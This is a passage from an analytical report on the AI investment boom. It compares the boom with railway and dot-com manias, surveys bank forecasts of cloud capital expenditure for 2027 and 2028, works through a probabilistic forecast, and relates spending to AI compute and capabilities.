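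Estimates for 2025 were lower and depended on what counted as AI investment. Advisor Perspectives (2025) put it at 1.2 to 1.3 percent of output. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated 1 percent, but counted only data centers and factories that make computer equipment. Adding all other computer equipment and software raised their figure to 5 percent, slightly above the record set in 2000. That 5 percent is not comparable with the 1.2 percent for telecommunications, which leaves out the large investment in office computers and software during the 1990s boom.

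Investment is also a poor measure of what a country produces. A server assembled in Mexico counts as American investment when an American company installs it, so statisticians subtract imports to calculate gross domestic product (GDP). In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) made this adjustment to US national accounts data for the first three quarters of 2025. They found that technology investment added more than 1 percentage point to annualized growth in the first quarter before imports were subtracted and about 0.3 points after. The net contributions in the next two quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 points, while consumer spending added 1.7 and 2.4.

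The economists conclude that technology investment, net of imports, supplied around a fifth of growth over the nine months, although their quarterly figures imply closer to 15 percent. They cannot separate AI from other computer equipment and software. Technology's share of growth was larger when measured by what industries produce, about 40 percent in the first half of the year, because that method also counts the services that existing data centers sell.

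Their cost figures give a rough idea of how much AI spending goes to domestic production. Installing one rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips costs about $4.5 million, including $3 million for the rack itself. If companies import every rack, only a third of the spending pays for American work, which equals about 0.7 percent of output rather than 2 percent. The true figure is higher because Nvidia designs the chips in the United States and earns large profits there, which the official statistics may partly miss.

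So a halt to AI construction would do less direct damage to American output than the 2 percent suggests, and more to suppliers in countries such as Taiwan and Mexico. Britain had no such protection when it built its railways, because most of the money went to local land and labor. The indirect damage could still be large. Growth slowed by more than 1 percentage point on average after the booms that Aldasoro and colleagues examined. It slowed most after the dot-com boom, one of the smaller ones, when share prices fell along with investment.

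### What follows a sharp rise in share prices

The sample is much larger for share prices. The economist Eugene Fama has argued that nobody can identify a bubble in advance, because shares that have risen a lot do not go on to earn unusually low returns. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) tested this on American industries since the 1920s.

"Bubbles for Fama" examines every US industry whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. To exclude recoveries from a slump, it also requires a gain of at least 50 percent over five years. This left 40 cases between 1928 and 2012. The paper defines a crash as a fall of at least 40 percent from a peak within the next two years. It repeats the analysis on 107 cases in 31 other countries.

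| Rise over two years, both in total and above the market | Share that crashed, United States | Share that crashed, other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Any industry at any time | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% (21 of 40) | 50% (53 of 107) |
| At least 150% | 80% (12 of 15) | 67% (34 of 51) |

Fama was right about average returns. The 40 American industries gained 7 percent on average in the following year and nothing over two years, about the same as the market. But the 19 industries that didn't crash rose another 46 percent in two years, while the 21 that crashed lost 42 percent.

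Even a correct warning was hard to profit from, because in the American cases that crashed, prices rose another 30 percent after the run-up first met the test and took about five or six months to peak. Crashes were more common when volatility had increased, when companies had issued many new shares, when prices had accelerated and when the share prices of newer companies had risen faster than those of older ones. On this evidence, the record listings of 2026 are a warning sign. Fast sales growth did not reliably protect an industry from a crash, so Nvidia's revenue is less reassuring than it looks.

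The 40 cases provide less evidence than 40 independent ones would, because four are parts of the dot-com boom and four others belong to 1929. If all 40 were independent, the true crash rate would probably lie between 37 and 67 percent, but if they amounted to only 15 separate episodes, the range would widen to 29 to 75 percent. Greenwood and colleagues adjusted their statistical tests for this clustering. The foreign cases show a similar pattern, though many of them come from the same worldwide booms.

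The 53 percent figure applies to an industry when it first passes the threshold, so a forecaster applying it to AI has to check whether AI shares have beaten the market by that much and, if so, when they first did. The answers may differ for chip makers and cloud companies. The study covers only listed shares, and it does not measure whether companies cut their investment after a crash.

### The tests proposed in "Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?"

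Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, ask directly whether AI is in a bubble. They would examine chips, cloud companies, data centers, labs and applications separately, using five steps:

1. Measure how much of a company's business really depends on AI.
2. Estimate what its expected profits are worth and compare that with its price.
3. Test whether the price is growing explosively.
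4. Measure hype, through news coverage, search trends and share issues.
5. Check whether revenue can pay for the equipment.

The main test in the third step compares each change in price with the price level just before it. When a higher price predicts a larger rise, growth feeds on itself, and repeating the test over many start and end dates shows when this began. Profits that grow explosively produce the same pattern as a bubble, a known flaw in the test that Wang and Chen acknowledge.

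Wang and Chen present a research design and review other people's evidence up to May 2026, but they carried out none of these tests. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some places. They see the most risk in highly valued private labs, application companies with thin profits and speculative data center projects, and the least in the large companies that already earn money from AI equipment.

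That judgment is plausible, but it adds no independent evidence to a forecast. The four verdicts a segment can receive, from "buildout" to "fragile bubble", have no numerical thresholds, so two analysts with the same data could disagree about which applies. The comparison with seven earlier technologies also contains no figures.

The payback formula in the fifth step needs correcting before anyone uses it, because it divides one year's capital expenditure by the life of the equipment and so leaves out depreciation on everything bought earlier. A company that spends $100 billion every year on equipment that lasts five years has $100 billion of depreciation a year, but the formula gives only $20 billion.

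### How well the comparison fits AI

AI differs most from the earlier booms in who pays for it. Individual investors, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters, supplied almost all the money for the British railways, and many had nothing else to fall back on. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have large profitable businesses outside AI. Their wealth makes bankruptcy unlikely, but it doesn't guarantee that they will keep building. A rich company can improve its free cash flow immediately by canceling next year's projects.

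AI companies also fill new capacity quickly. In 2002 only 2.7 percent of America's fiber-optic lines were in use, whereas Carpinelli and colleagues describe AI data centers as running broadly at full capacity. They calculate that a data center pays for itself in about a year. A rack costs $4.5 million to install and $0.2 million a year to run. At the prices cloud companies quoted in October 2025, renting one cost between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year.

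Those prices were for short rentals and cannot be typical. If the $409 billion that the four largest spenders invested in 2025 earned rent at even the lowest of those prices, it would bring in about $600 billion a year. The three largest cloud businesses together took in about $350 billion from all their customers in the year to September 2025. Some of the new capacity was unfinished or served the companies' own products, but that hardly explains such a large gap.

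Heavily used equipment can also be a bad investment, as it was for the British railways. Their total revenue rose 87 percent between 1844 and 1850, from £7.3 million to £13.8 million, but the network nearly tripled, so revenue per mile fell by more than a third. Odlyzko reports that promoters had promised lines that would cost £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year, a 10 percent return before running costs. The new lines mostly brought in £1,000 to £1,500 a mile and cost 50 to 100 percent more than promised, which works out to a return of 2.5 to 5 percent on the same basis. For AI, the equivalent warning sign would be revenue per chip falling while usage still grows.

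Other features make AI look more fragile than the railways. Track laid in the 1840s could carry trains for decades, while AI chips may be worth running for only three to six years. In the cost figures above, land, buildings, power and cooling make up a third of the cost of a data center. If construction stopped, they would still be useful ten years later, but most of the rest would not.

Debt is growing too, and it makes a fall worse because lenders can force a company to sell equipment when nobody wants to buy it. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models companies competing for a few dominant positions. Each spends more than it would if it ignored its rivals, and total investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, or three times if lower prices attract few extra customers. In the model, larger booms lead to deeper busts, and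 debt makes a bust more likely. The overspending follows largely from the assumption that a few winners take most of the market. If several labs can prosper, the excess should be smaller.

Finally, the railways had thousands of customers, and no single one mattered much. Two labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, account for a large part of the demand for AI data centers. If one of them failed to raise a funding round, more capacity could therefore go unused than a recession would have idled on a Victorian railway.

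### Overpriced shares, falling investment and disappointing technology

People who call AI a bubble may be making any of three claims. The British railways of the 1840s show that some of these claims can be true of a boom even when others are false.

| Claim | What would settle it | Answer for the British railways |
|---|---|---|
| Shares are overpriced | Later profits, compared with those the price assumed | Yes: shares fell 64% from 1845 to 1849 |
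| Investment will fall | Later capital expenditure | Yes, but it first rose for two more years |
| The technology will disappoint | What users gain from it | No |

Railway shares peaked in the summer of 1845, but investment did not peak until 1847 because of the way companies raised money. An investor might pay £1 for a £20 share and owe the other £19 whenever the company called for it, so building continued long after enthusiasm had gone. Purchase commitments like Alphabet's could have the same effect today, so a crash in AI shares might not reduce capital expenditure for a year or more. It would affect new funding rounds sooner, because investors in a private company have usually promised nothing beyond the current round.

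Overpriced shares can also stay overpriced. The economist Robert Shiller warned about American share prices in December 1996, but they doubled before they fell.

Investment can fall steeply even if shares are fairly priced and demand never drops, because companies buy most of their equipment to expand. Suppose spending on chips has grown 70 percent a year, close to the recent pace for the large cloud companies, and demand for capacity then levels off. Companies would only have to replace chips that wear out. If chips last six years, the next ones to replace are the much smaller batch bought five years before the final year of growth, so spending falls by 93 percent. If they last three years, it falls by 65 percent. The example is extreme, since demand seldom stops growing overnight, but it explains why railway building could collapse while traffic kept rising.

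A fall in investment is weak evidence about the technology. Private investment in AI fell in 2022 and 2023 while the systems were improving. British railways took in £19 million a year in the 1850s and £52 million a year in the early 1870s, according to richardjohnbr. Leunig estimates in *Time is money* that the time and fares railways saved passengers were worth little at first but more than 13 percent of GDP by 1912.

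Historians disagree about whether such gains justify the investment mania that funded them. In *Are bubbles good, actually?*, Harford (2025) asked three experts on bubbles, William Quinn, John Turner and Andrew Odlyzko, and found that they took a less positive view than the popular one, that some investors lost money but the country got its railways. Parliament approved about 8,000 miles of line during the mania, but companies built only about half. The historian Richard White, whom Thompson quotes, lists bankruptcies, two depressions and environmental harm among the legacies of America's transcontinental railroads, but also credits them with creating modernity.

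## How to combine the evidence into a forecast

Past booms give a rough idea of how often investment peaks, but banks and research firms publish forecasts for particular years. Most cover capital expenditure by the large cloud companies. Current growth forecasts for 2027 are all about 25 percent or higher. For 2028, they range from growth of about 20 percent to a decline of about 10 percent.

### What banks and research firms expect

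TrendForce forecasts the highest total for 2027. In October 2026 it raised its growth forecast for nine cloud companies in the United States and China from 50 percent to 60 percent, which puts their capital spending above $1.5 trillion. 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to higher prices and early payments to suppliers.

According to 东方财富网's *AI资本开支狂飙进入尾声？* (2026), JPMorgan strategists Tarek Hamid and Nathaniel Rosenbaum expect AI-related capital expenditure to almost double in 2027, to $1.4 trillion. By early 2028, they expect it to grow little or not at all from one quarter to the next. *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文, 2026), a news round-up, adds forecasts from Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and two London research firms, Capital Economics and Entext. Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*,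 a reprint of a July 2026 Reuters story, gives forecasts from the Swiss bank UBS.

The newest forecast comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. 中财网's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026) reported on December 7 that Bloomberg's analysts had cut their forecast of capital spending by the specialist cloud companies from 2027 to 2030 by about 40 percent, from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion. They also lowered their forecasts for Microsoft by 11 percent and for Amazon by 2 percent. The analysts blame trouble with permits, construction and loans (何, 2026, *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成 AI資料中心擴建腳步放緩*) and a political push for tighter control of data centers after the November elections.

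The table also includes S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), the average of analysts' estimates in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, the baseline in Goldman Sachs Global Institute's *Tracking Trillions* (2026), and Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). The last forecast is for AI investment to equal 1.8 percent of American output in 2026, 2.5 percent in 2027 and 2.8 percent in 2028. If output grows 4.5 percent a year in current dollars, those shares imply that AI investment will grow about 45 percent in 2027 and 17 percent in 2028.

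| Forecaster | Date | Spending covered | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | October 2026 | Nine cloud companies, US and China | +60%, above $1.5 trillion | – |
| JPMorgan | November 2026 | AI-related capital expenditure | Almost doubles, to $1.4 trillion | Quarterly growth near zero |
| Goldman Sachs | By November 2026 | Large cloud companies | +50%, $1.2 trillion | – |
| Goldman Sachs | August 2026 | AI investment in the US | about +45% | about +17% |
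| Goldman Sachs Global Institute | Spring 2026 | All AI capital expenditure | +32%, $1.01 trillion | +21%, $1.22 trillion |
| S&P Global Ratings | August 2026 | Five large cloud companies and SpaceX | above $1.3 trillion | Slower growth |
| Analysts' average (Vanguard) | 2026 | Large cloud companies | about +42%, $1.1 trillion | about +9%, $1.2 trillion |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | December 2026 | Large and specialist cloud companies | about +40% | +7% to +9% |
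| UBS | July 2026 | Large cloud companies | +25% | +6% |
| Entext | By November 2026 | Large cloud companies | about +25% | – |
| Morgan Stanley | By November 2026 | Cloud companies | – | +12% |
| Capital Economics | November 2026 | AI investment | – | about −10% |

Some of these figures are less certain than they look. The fall of 10 percent comes from Vicky Redwood of Capital Economics, and 文's wording suggests that she was describing a scenario. Redwood thinks such a fall would reduce American economic growth by only 0.1 percentage points. A year earlier, Capital Economics' *AI investment boom to power economy* had predicted a boom lasting several years, which would still be correct if spending peaked in 2027. It is also unclear which companies Bloomberg's growth rates cover. 何 applies them to large and specialist cloud companies together, but 中财网's wording could mean the specialists alone.

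UBS's forecast is already out of date for 2026, because the $673 billion it expected is less than the four largest spenders now plan.

Economists at JPMorgan, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley also expect AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027, according to 金融界's *摩根大通等机构预计2027年美国GDP增速放缓至1.9%至2.5%，AI投资增速预计趋缓* (2026). None of them expects a collapse. Bank of America warns that continued double-digit growth could raise wages and inflation, while a sudden drop would hurt share prices, consumer spending and jobs.

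### Why the totals differ

Published totals for 2026 alone run from $581 billion to about $1 trillion. Both figures come from Goldman Sachs. The larger is worldwide spending, and the smaller is the part spent in the United States, which is lower because American companies build many data centers abroad. To estimate the worldwide total, Goldman starts with the $794 billion that analysts expected the large American cloud companies to spend and adds spending by other listed companies, private companies and foreign companies. It then subtracts what the large cloud companies spent in 2022, assuming that nearly all growth since then has been for AI.

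Goldman Sachs also leaves out leased equipment where it can, because the owner may already have counted it. The bank checked its total against suppliers' profits and against trade statistics, and both methods gave about the same answer.

These choices affect growth rates as well as totals. Suppose the four largest spenders raise their capital expenditure by 50 percent, from $730 billion to $1,095 billion. If $150 billion of each year's spending is unrelated to AI, AI spending rises from $580 billion to $945 billion, or 63 percent. So if JPMorgan counts only AI spending, its near-doubling is closer to Goldman's 50 percent than it seems, and averaging the two would make little sense. TrendForce's total is higher than most partly because it covers four Chinese companies.

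### What JPMorgan thinks the buildout will cost

In June 2026 JPMorgan estimated that the large data center operators would spend about $5.5 trillion by 2030, $400 billion more than it had expected in November 2025. 金融界's *摩根大通预计到2030年 AI基础设施建设总花费将达5.5万亿美元* (2026) lists the bank's expected sources for the money. In the table, leveraged finance means loans and bonds for riskier borrowers, structured products are bonds backed by a pool of payments such as rents, and alternative capital includes private credit.

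| Source of money | Amount by 2030 ($ billions) |
|---|---|
| Investment-grade bonds | 2,100 |
| Alternative capital | 1,400 |
| The companies' own cash flow | 1,000 |
| New shares | 400 |
| Leveraged finance | 350 |
| Structured products | 300 |

About three-quarters of this money is debt. 中财网's *摩根大通：2027年AI债融资4500亿后进入平台期* (2026) reports that by November JPMorgan had revised its forecast and expected the industry to build 151 gigawatts of data centers from 2027 to 2031 for $7 trillion. That is $46 billion per gigawatt, within the range the IEA gives for an advanced AI data center. JPMorgan expects equity, mostly the companies' own cash flow, to supply $2.9 trillion. It raised equity's share of the total from about 25 to 41 percent because it thinks debt markets are close to their limit.

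Spread over five years, the $7 trillion comes to $1.4 trillion a year, the same amount JPMorgan expects for 2027. If both figures cover the same spending, the bank expects no growth on average between 2027 and 2031.

JPMorgan expects companies to sell $450 billion of investment-grade bonds for AI in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026. Much of that money is for projects that companies will build in 2028, so strong bond sales in 2027 would be evidence that spending will continue that year.

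### How accurate such forecasts have been

Analysts have badly underestimated capital expenditure three years in a row. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) found that the average forecast at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied growth of about 20 percent. In December 2025 analysts expected the large cloud companies to spend $527 billion in 2026, about 27 percent more than the $416 billion that Vanguard's chart shows for 2025, but ComSoc Techblog's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) described growth of 36 percent as a common forecast.

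| Year | Growth analysts expected | Growth in Vanguard's data | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 20% | 56% | 36 |
| 2025 | about 20% | 73% | 53 |
| 2026 | about 27% | about 87% | about 60 |

The 2026 figure is an estimate, since the year isn't over, but going by the companies' own plans, the error is about the same size.

TrendForce corrected such an error in small steps as it revised its growth forecast for 2026. The totals in its *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) imply growth of about 24 percent, and its *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* (2025) raised the forecast to 40 percent a month later. The next forecast was 61 percent, according to EMSNow's *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026*. TrendForce then raised it to 79 percent in May 2026, 98 percent in August and 106 percent in October. The list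 of companies grew from eight to nine during these revisions, which affects the dollar totals more than the growth rates.

Forecasts for 2027 have also begun to rise. In June 2026 the average forecast was $920 billion, or growth of 22 percent, according to a Goldman Sachs note quoted by the Danish newsletter Ugebrev.dk. Vanguard's chart shows $1.1 trillion. TrendForce expected the nine companies it tracks to spend about $1.3 trillion when it made its forecast in August, and raised that to about $1.5 trillion in October.

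The three errors are limited evidence that spending in 2028 will also beat the forecasts, because they all come from one boom, much like the forecasting errors on AI capabilities. In 2023, just before Goldman's comparison starts, spending fell 3 percent. Higher spending than expected in 2027 would also make growth in 2028 harder, because it would raise the base. If the companies spent $1.5 trillion in 2027 instead of $1.1 trillion, and analysts were right about $1.2 trillion for 2028, spending would fall by 20 percent. A forecaster who raises the forecast for one year therefore has to reconsider the forecast for the other.

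### A worked forecast for 2028

The following example illustrates the method by forecasting whether Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will together report capital expenditure more than 10 percent higher in calendar 2028 than in 2027, in current dollars and as first published. Several of the inputs are judgments that another forecaster could reasonably change.

Annual spending can rise even after quarterly spending stops growing. The four companies plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026, including about $220 billion in the fourth quarter. If they kept spending $220 billion a quarter, the total for 2027 would be $880 billion, a rise of 21 percent. The table illustrates the same effect for 2028, assuming that quarterly spending grows at a steady rate through 2027 and then stops growing.

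| Growth in 2027 | Growth per quarter during 2027 | Growth in 2028 if every quarter matches the last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.5% | 2% |
| 40% | 6% | 9% |
| 60% | 12% | 17% |

If spending grows by more than about 43 percent in 2027, a flat 2028 would still count as growth. The answer to this question could therefore be yes even if JPMorgan's forecast of near-zero quarterly growth is correct.

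**Base rate.** In Vanguard's data, spending by the large cloud companies rose by more than 10 percent in five of the six years from 2021 to 2026. Six years is a small sample, so it is prudent to add one imaginary year above 10 percent and one below, which gives 6 out of 8, or 75 percent. The past booms suggest a 62 percent chance of two more years without a peak. Growth sometimes falls below 10 percent before the peak, so 55 percent seems a fairer estimate of the chance that growth stays above 10 percent. The average of 75 and 55 is 65 percent.

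This figure is easiest to adjust as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 65 percent means odds of 65 to 35, or 1.86. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the ratio of how likely the evidence would be if spending grew in 2028 to how likely it would be if spending didn't. A ratio below 1 lowers the forecast.

The signs from **finance** are moderately bad. In most of its models, S&P Global Ratings assumes that the growth of capital expenditure slows in 2028. Investors are also getting choosier. After companies sold about $75 billion more bonds than usual in June and July 2026, the extra interest on some large cloud companies' bonds over government bonds rose by about 0.15 percentage points, according to 金融界's *小摩：AI资本开支持续扩张 科技企业今年发债规模或达5400亿美元* (2026). S&P cut Oracle's credit rating, and Oracle's bonds traded almost like junk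 bonds, the debt of risky borrowers.

But the four largest spenders don't need much outside money to increase their spending by just over 10 percent. If their spending rises 50 percent in 2027 and 10 percent in 2028 while their operating cash flow grows 20 percent a year, they have to find about $450 billion over the two years. The sources considered earlier could supply almost three times as much. *What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026) reports that JPMorgan still thought in June that the cycle could continue. Greg Jensen of the hedge fund Bridgewater went further in late 2025, before most of the companies ran out of free cash flow. He argues in *The AI Boom Has Reached a More Dangerous Phase* that their leaders see so much at stake that falling share prices and higher interest rates will hardly slow them. A ratio of 0.8 allows for both sides.

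**Revenue.** The two labs' sales are growing fast, and data centers are full. But the research firm Gartner expects spending on AI data centers to far exceed revenue through 2030 (Cooter, 2026, *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*), though some of the equipment will keep earning money after that. The labs' sales may or may not reach the level needed by late 2027, so this evidence supports growth only weakly, with a ratio of 1.2.

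Physical shortages have increased spending by raising prices, which can fall again. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that contract prices for server memory will rise about 270 percent in 2026, after rising 64 percent in the second half of 2025. TrendForce expects memory to account for 47 percent of the cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027.

The 68 percent is hard to believe. If total spending rose 50 percent, as TrendForce assumed at the time, spending on everything except memory would have to fall by 9 percent, even though TrendForce expects 36 percent more AI servers that year. Memory would also take a larger share of spending than all servers and networking now take at Alphabet. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of the $190 billion it planned in May 2026 to higher component costs, according to TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center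 Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026). That is 13 percent of the total, which is large but far below TrendForce's estimate.

Even if memory were a smaller share of spending, it would matter in 2028, because new memory factories start producing in the second half of 2027 and could lower prices. Suppose memory makes up 40 percent of spending in 2027 and its price then falls 30 percent. The same purchases would cost 12 percent less, so the companies would have to buy 25 percent more equipment to raise spending by 10 percent. The ratio for supply is 0.7.

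| Step | Ratio | Odds | Chance of growth above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | – | 1.86 | 65% |
| After finance | 0.8 | 1.49 | 60% |
| After revenue | 1.2 | 1.78 | 64% |
| After supply | 0.7 | 1.25 | 56% |

That rounds to 55 percent for growth, leaving 45 percent for the other two outcomes. Most published forecasts below 10 percent are for flattening. But past booms ended in steep falls, and cheaper memory could turn a flat year into a contraction. Flattening therefore gets 25 percent and contraction 20 percent.

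The next table changes one input at a time and keeps flattening and contraction in the same proportion to each other.

| Change | Growth | Flattening | Contraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| Base rate of 50% instead of 65% | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Base rate of 75% | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Finance ratio of 0.4 instead of 0.8 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Supply ratio of 1 instead of 0.7 | 64% | 20% | 16% |

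A forecaster can also change the final weights directly. Raising the weight on contraction from 20 to 35 percent, and shrinking the other two weights in proportion, lowers the weight on growth from 55 to 45 percent.

We can check the 55 percent result against the published forecasts. The seven growth rates for 2028 in the first table have a median of about 9 percent, just under the 10 percent threshold. If errors around that median follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the chance of growth above the threshold is 49 percent. If analysts' forecasts are still 10 points too low, the chance is 62 percent. Our result lies between the two, but the check isn't independent because everyone is looking at the same companies.

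### The same method for private investment

The stock market listings of 2026 matter more for Stanford HAI's private investment series than anything in the calculation above. The question here is whether private investment in AI will be more than 10 percent higher in 2027 than in 2026. The series rose by more than 10 percent in six of the eight years from 2018 to 2025. Adding one imaginary year that passed that threshold and one that didn't gives a base rate of 70 percent.

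That base rate hardly applies to 2027. Growth of more than 10 percent would require about $790 billion in 2027, up from roughly $718 billion in 2026. Anthropic and xAI, which together raised about $115 billion privately in 2026, will add nothing to the 2027 total. If OpenAI again raises $132 billion, all other companies would have to raise 40 percent more than in 2026, or 68 percent more if OpenAI raises nothing privately. Yet quarterly investment outside the two big labs barely grew during 2026.

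| OpenAI's private fundraising in 2027 | Weight | Growth | Flattening | Contraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least $100 billion | 40% | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Less than $100 billion | 60% | 10% | 15% | 75% |
| Both cases combined | 100% | 18% | 19% | 63% |

OpenAI gets the lower weight for a very large round because it expects to be ready for its own listing in 2027. Raising that weight from 40 to 70 percent would lift the chance of growth only to 24 percent, and contraction would still be the most likely outcome at 54 percent. So a forecaster can, without contradiction, expect capital expenditure to keep rising while private investment falls.

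### Signals that should change the forecast

Goldman Sachs recommends watching many indicators together, including imports of chip-making machines into Taiwan and South Korea, business surveys, import prices, memory prices and rental prices for AI chips. In August 2026 all of them were near the top of their range since 2022.

The table adds signals from the companies' accounts and from the bond market. Its last column shows roughly how many percentage points each signal would add to or subtract from the 55 percent chance of growth in 2028. The thresholds and the points are judgments too, but fixing them in advance makes it harder to explain away bad news later.

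| Signal | Latest position | Threshold | Change in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four largest spenders' plans for 2028 | None published | More than 15% above 2027 | Up 25 |
| The same plans | None published | No higher than 2027 | Down 30 |
| Their combined quarterly spending | Up 84% in a year | Growth under 2% a quarter, two quarters in a row | Down 10 |
| Extra interest on their bonds | Rose about 0.15 points in summer 2026 | 0.5 points higher for a month | Down 10 |
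| Investment-grade bonds sold for AI in 2027 | $450 billion expected | Less than $300 billion | Down 10 |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue | About $130 billion a year | Under $250 billion a year in the third quarter of 2027 | Down 10 |
| The same revenue | About $130 billion a year | Over $380 billion a year in the third quarter of 2027 | Up 10 |
| Rent for chips at least four years old | Up 20% at Oracle | Falls 20% within six months | Down 10 |
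| Memory contract prices | Rising | Fall 20% over two quarters before mid-2028 | Down 10 |
| Nvidia's data center revenue | $108 billion a quarter | Falls two quarters in a row without a parts shortage | Down 15 |
| Dell's backlog of AI servers | $95 billion | Shrinks for two quarters while new orders fall | Down 5 |
| Goldman's leading indicators | Near the top of their range | Half of them below the middle of the range | Down 10 |

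The companies' own plans deserve the most weight because they come from the people who decide the spending. But they arrive late, usually with fourth-quarter results, so the plans for 2028 will probably not be complete before early 2028. Hints may come sooner. For example, 文 reports that Alibaba may lower its goal of building more than 20 gigawatts of data centers, and that Tencent is weighing how efficiently it spends on AI in 2028.

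A forecaster who cares about compute rather than spending should read the row on memory prices the other way around.

### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to extend an exponential curve without checking who would pay. The four largest spenders plan to invest $730 billion in 2026, 78 percent more than the year before. If their spending kept growing at that rate, it would reach $7.3 trillion in 2030, or about 19 percent of American output if output grows 4.5 percent a year. Goldman Sachs estimates that investment in earlier technologies of this kind peaked at 2 to 5 percent of output. The companies' operating cash flow, growing 20 percent a year, would cover only a fifth of the $7.3 trillion.

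The opposite mistake is to conclude from one weak quarter that spending has peaked. Suppose spending grows by an average of 6 percent a quarter, but late deliveries and payment dates make the figure vary with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Spending would then fall in about 23 percent of quarters, and the chance of at least one fall in a year would be about 64 percent, even if the underlying growth rate had not changed. The chance of a fall in both of two consecutive quarters would be about 5 percent, which is why several thresholds in the table require two quarters.

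A subtler error is to treat linked warnings as independent. Suppose that in one month the extra interest on cloud companies' bonds jumps, Bloomberg's analysts cut their forecasts again and a specialist cloud company cancels a data center. If each had a likelihood ratio of 0.6 and the three were independent, the chance of growth would fall from 55 to 21 percent. But expensive credit could explain all three, which would make them closer to a single warning, and a single warning would lower the chance only to 42 percent. The right forecast usually lies between the two, so a forecaster should ask whether the second warning would have been surprising after the first.

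The ratios in the worked example have the same weakness. If credit became scarce, start-ups would have less money to spend on AI models, so the labs' revenue would fall at the same time as the cloud companies' finances weakened.

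## What spending levels imply for AI capabilities

Spending improves AI models by buying more compute, but models also improve because researchers find better ways to train them. How much a spending slowdown would affect AI capabilities depends mostly on whether those discoveries would slow down too.

### From dollars to abilities

Spending on data centers pays for chips, buildings and power, which supply compute. A lab divides its compute among experiments to test researchers' ideas, final training runs for the models it releases, and serving users. Better methods multiply what the training compute achieves. A discovery that lets a lab train an equally capable model with half the compute helps as much as doubling the size of the data center.

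Researchers call the combined result effective compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, defines it as training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Over a year, effective compute grows by the factor

(growth in spending) × (growth in compute per dollar) × (gain from better methods).

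AI capabilities grow much more slowly than effective compute. As a rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in effective compute improves capabilities by about the same amount, so forecasters should compare growth on a logarithmic scale.

The compute available for serving users also affects capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly improve after their initial training, partly because developers let them use more compute when answering. A lab that is short of chips may therefore be unable to offer customers its models' full capabilities.

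### How a lab divides its compute

The best evidence comes from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which shows that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an invented example, with a similar split, of what a lab might disclose. In it, 64 percent of compute goes to research that makes models more capable, 19 percent to customers, 4 percent to filters that check for misuse and 4 percent to other research, while 7 percent sits idle. A reasonable working estimate for a lab like Anthropic is about two-thirds for research and training and somewhat under a third for customers. OpenAI has many more free users, so it may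 well use a larger share of its compute to serve them.

Neither source separates experiments from final training runs, but the final runs seem to account for only a small part of the research share. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates of these models' training compute have typically been too high.

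An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. A run of 10^26 operations would therefore take about 32,000 H100s three months. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, it would cost around $210 million, or 2 percent of Anthropic's half-year compute bill. Ten such runs would cost less than a quarter of the bill. Most of the research compute must go to experiments, to generating training data and to models that Anthropic hasn't released.

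The 10^26 figure includes training done after a model's initial training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. But the figure covers only "most" of the models, and the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, according to a reply to the post.

Even so, the number is surprisingly low, at about five times the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. If Anthropic's models had followed the fourfold yearly growth that Epoch AI examined, they would have reached 64 times GPT-4's compute in three years. Kaplan concludes that the recent growth in capabilities has come mostly from algorithmic progress.

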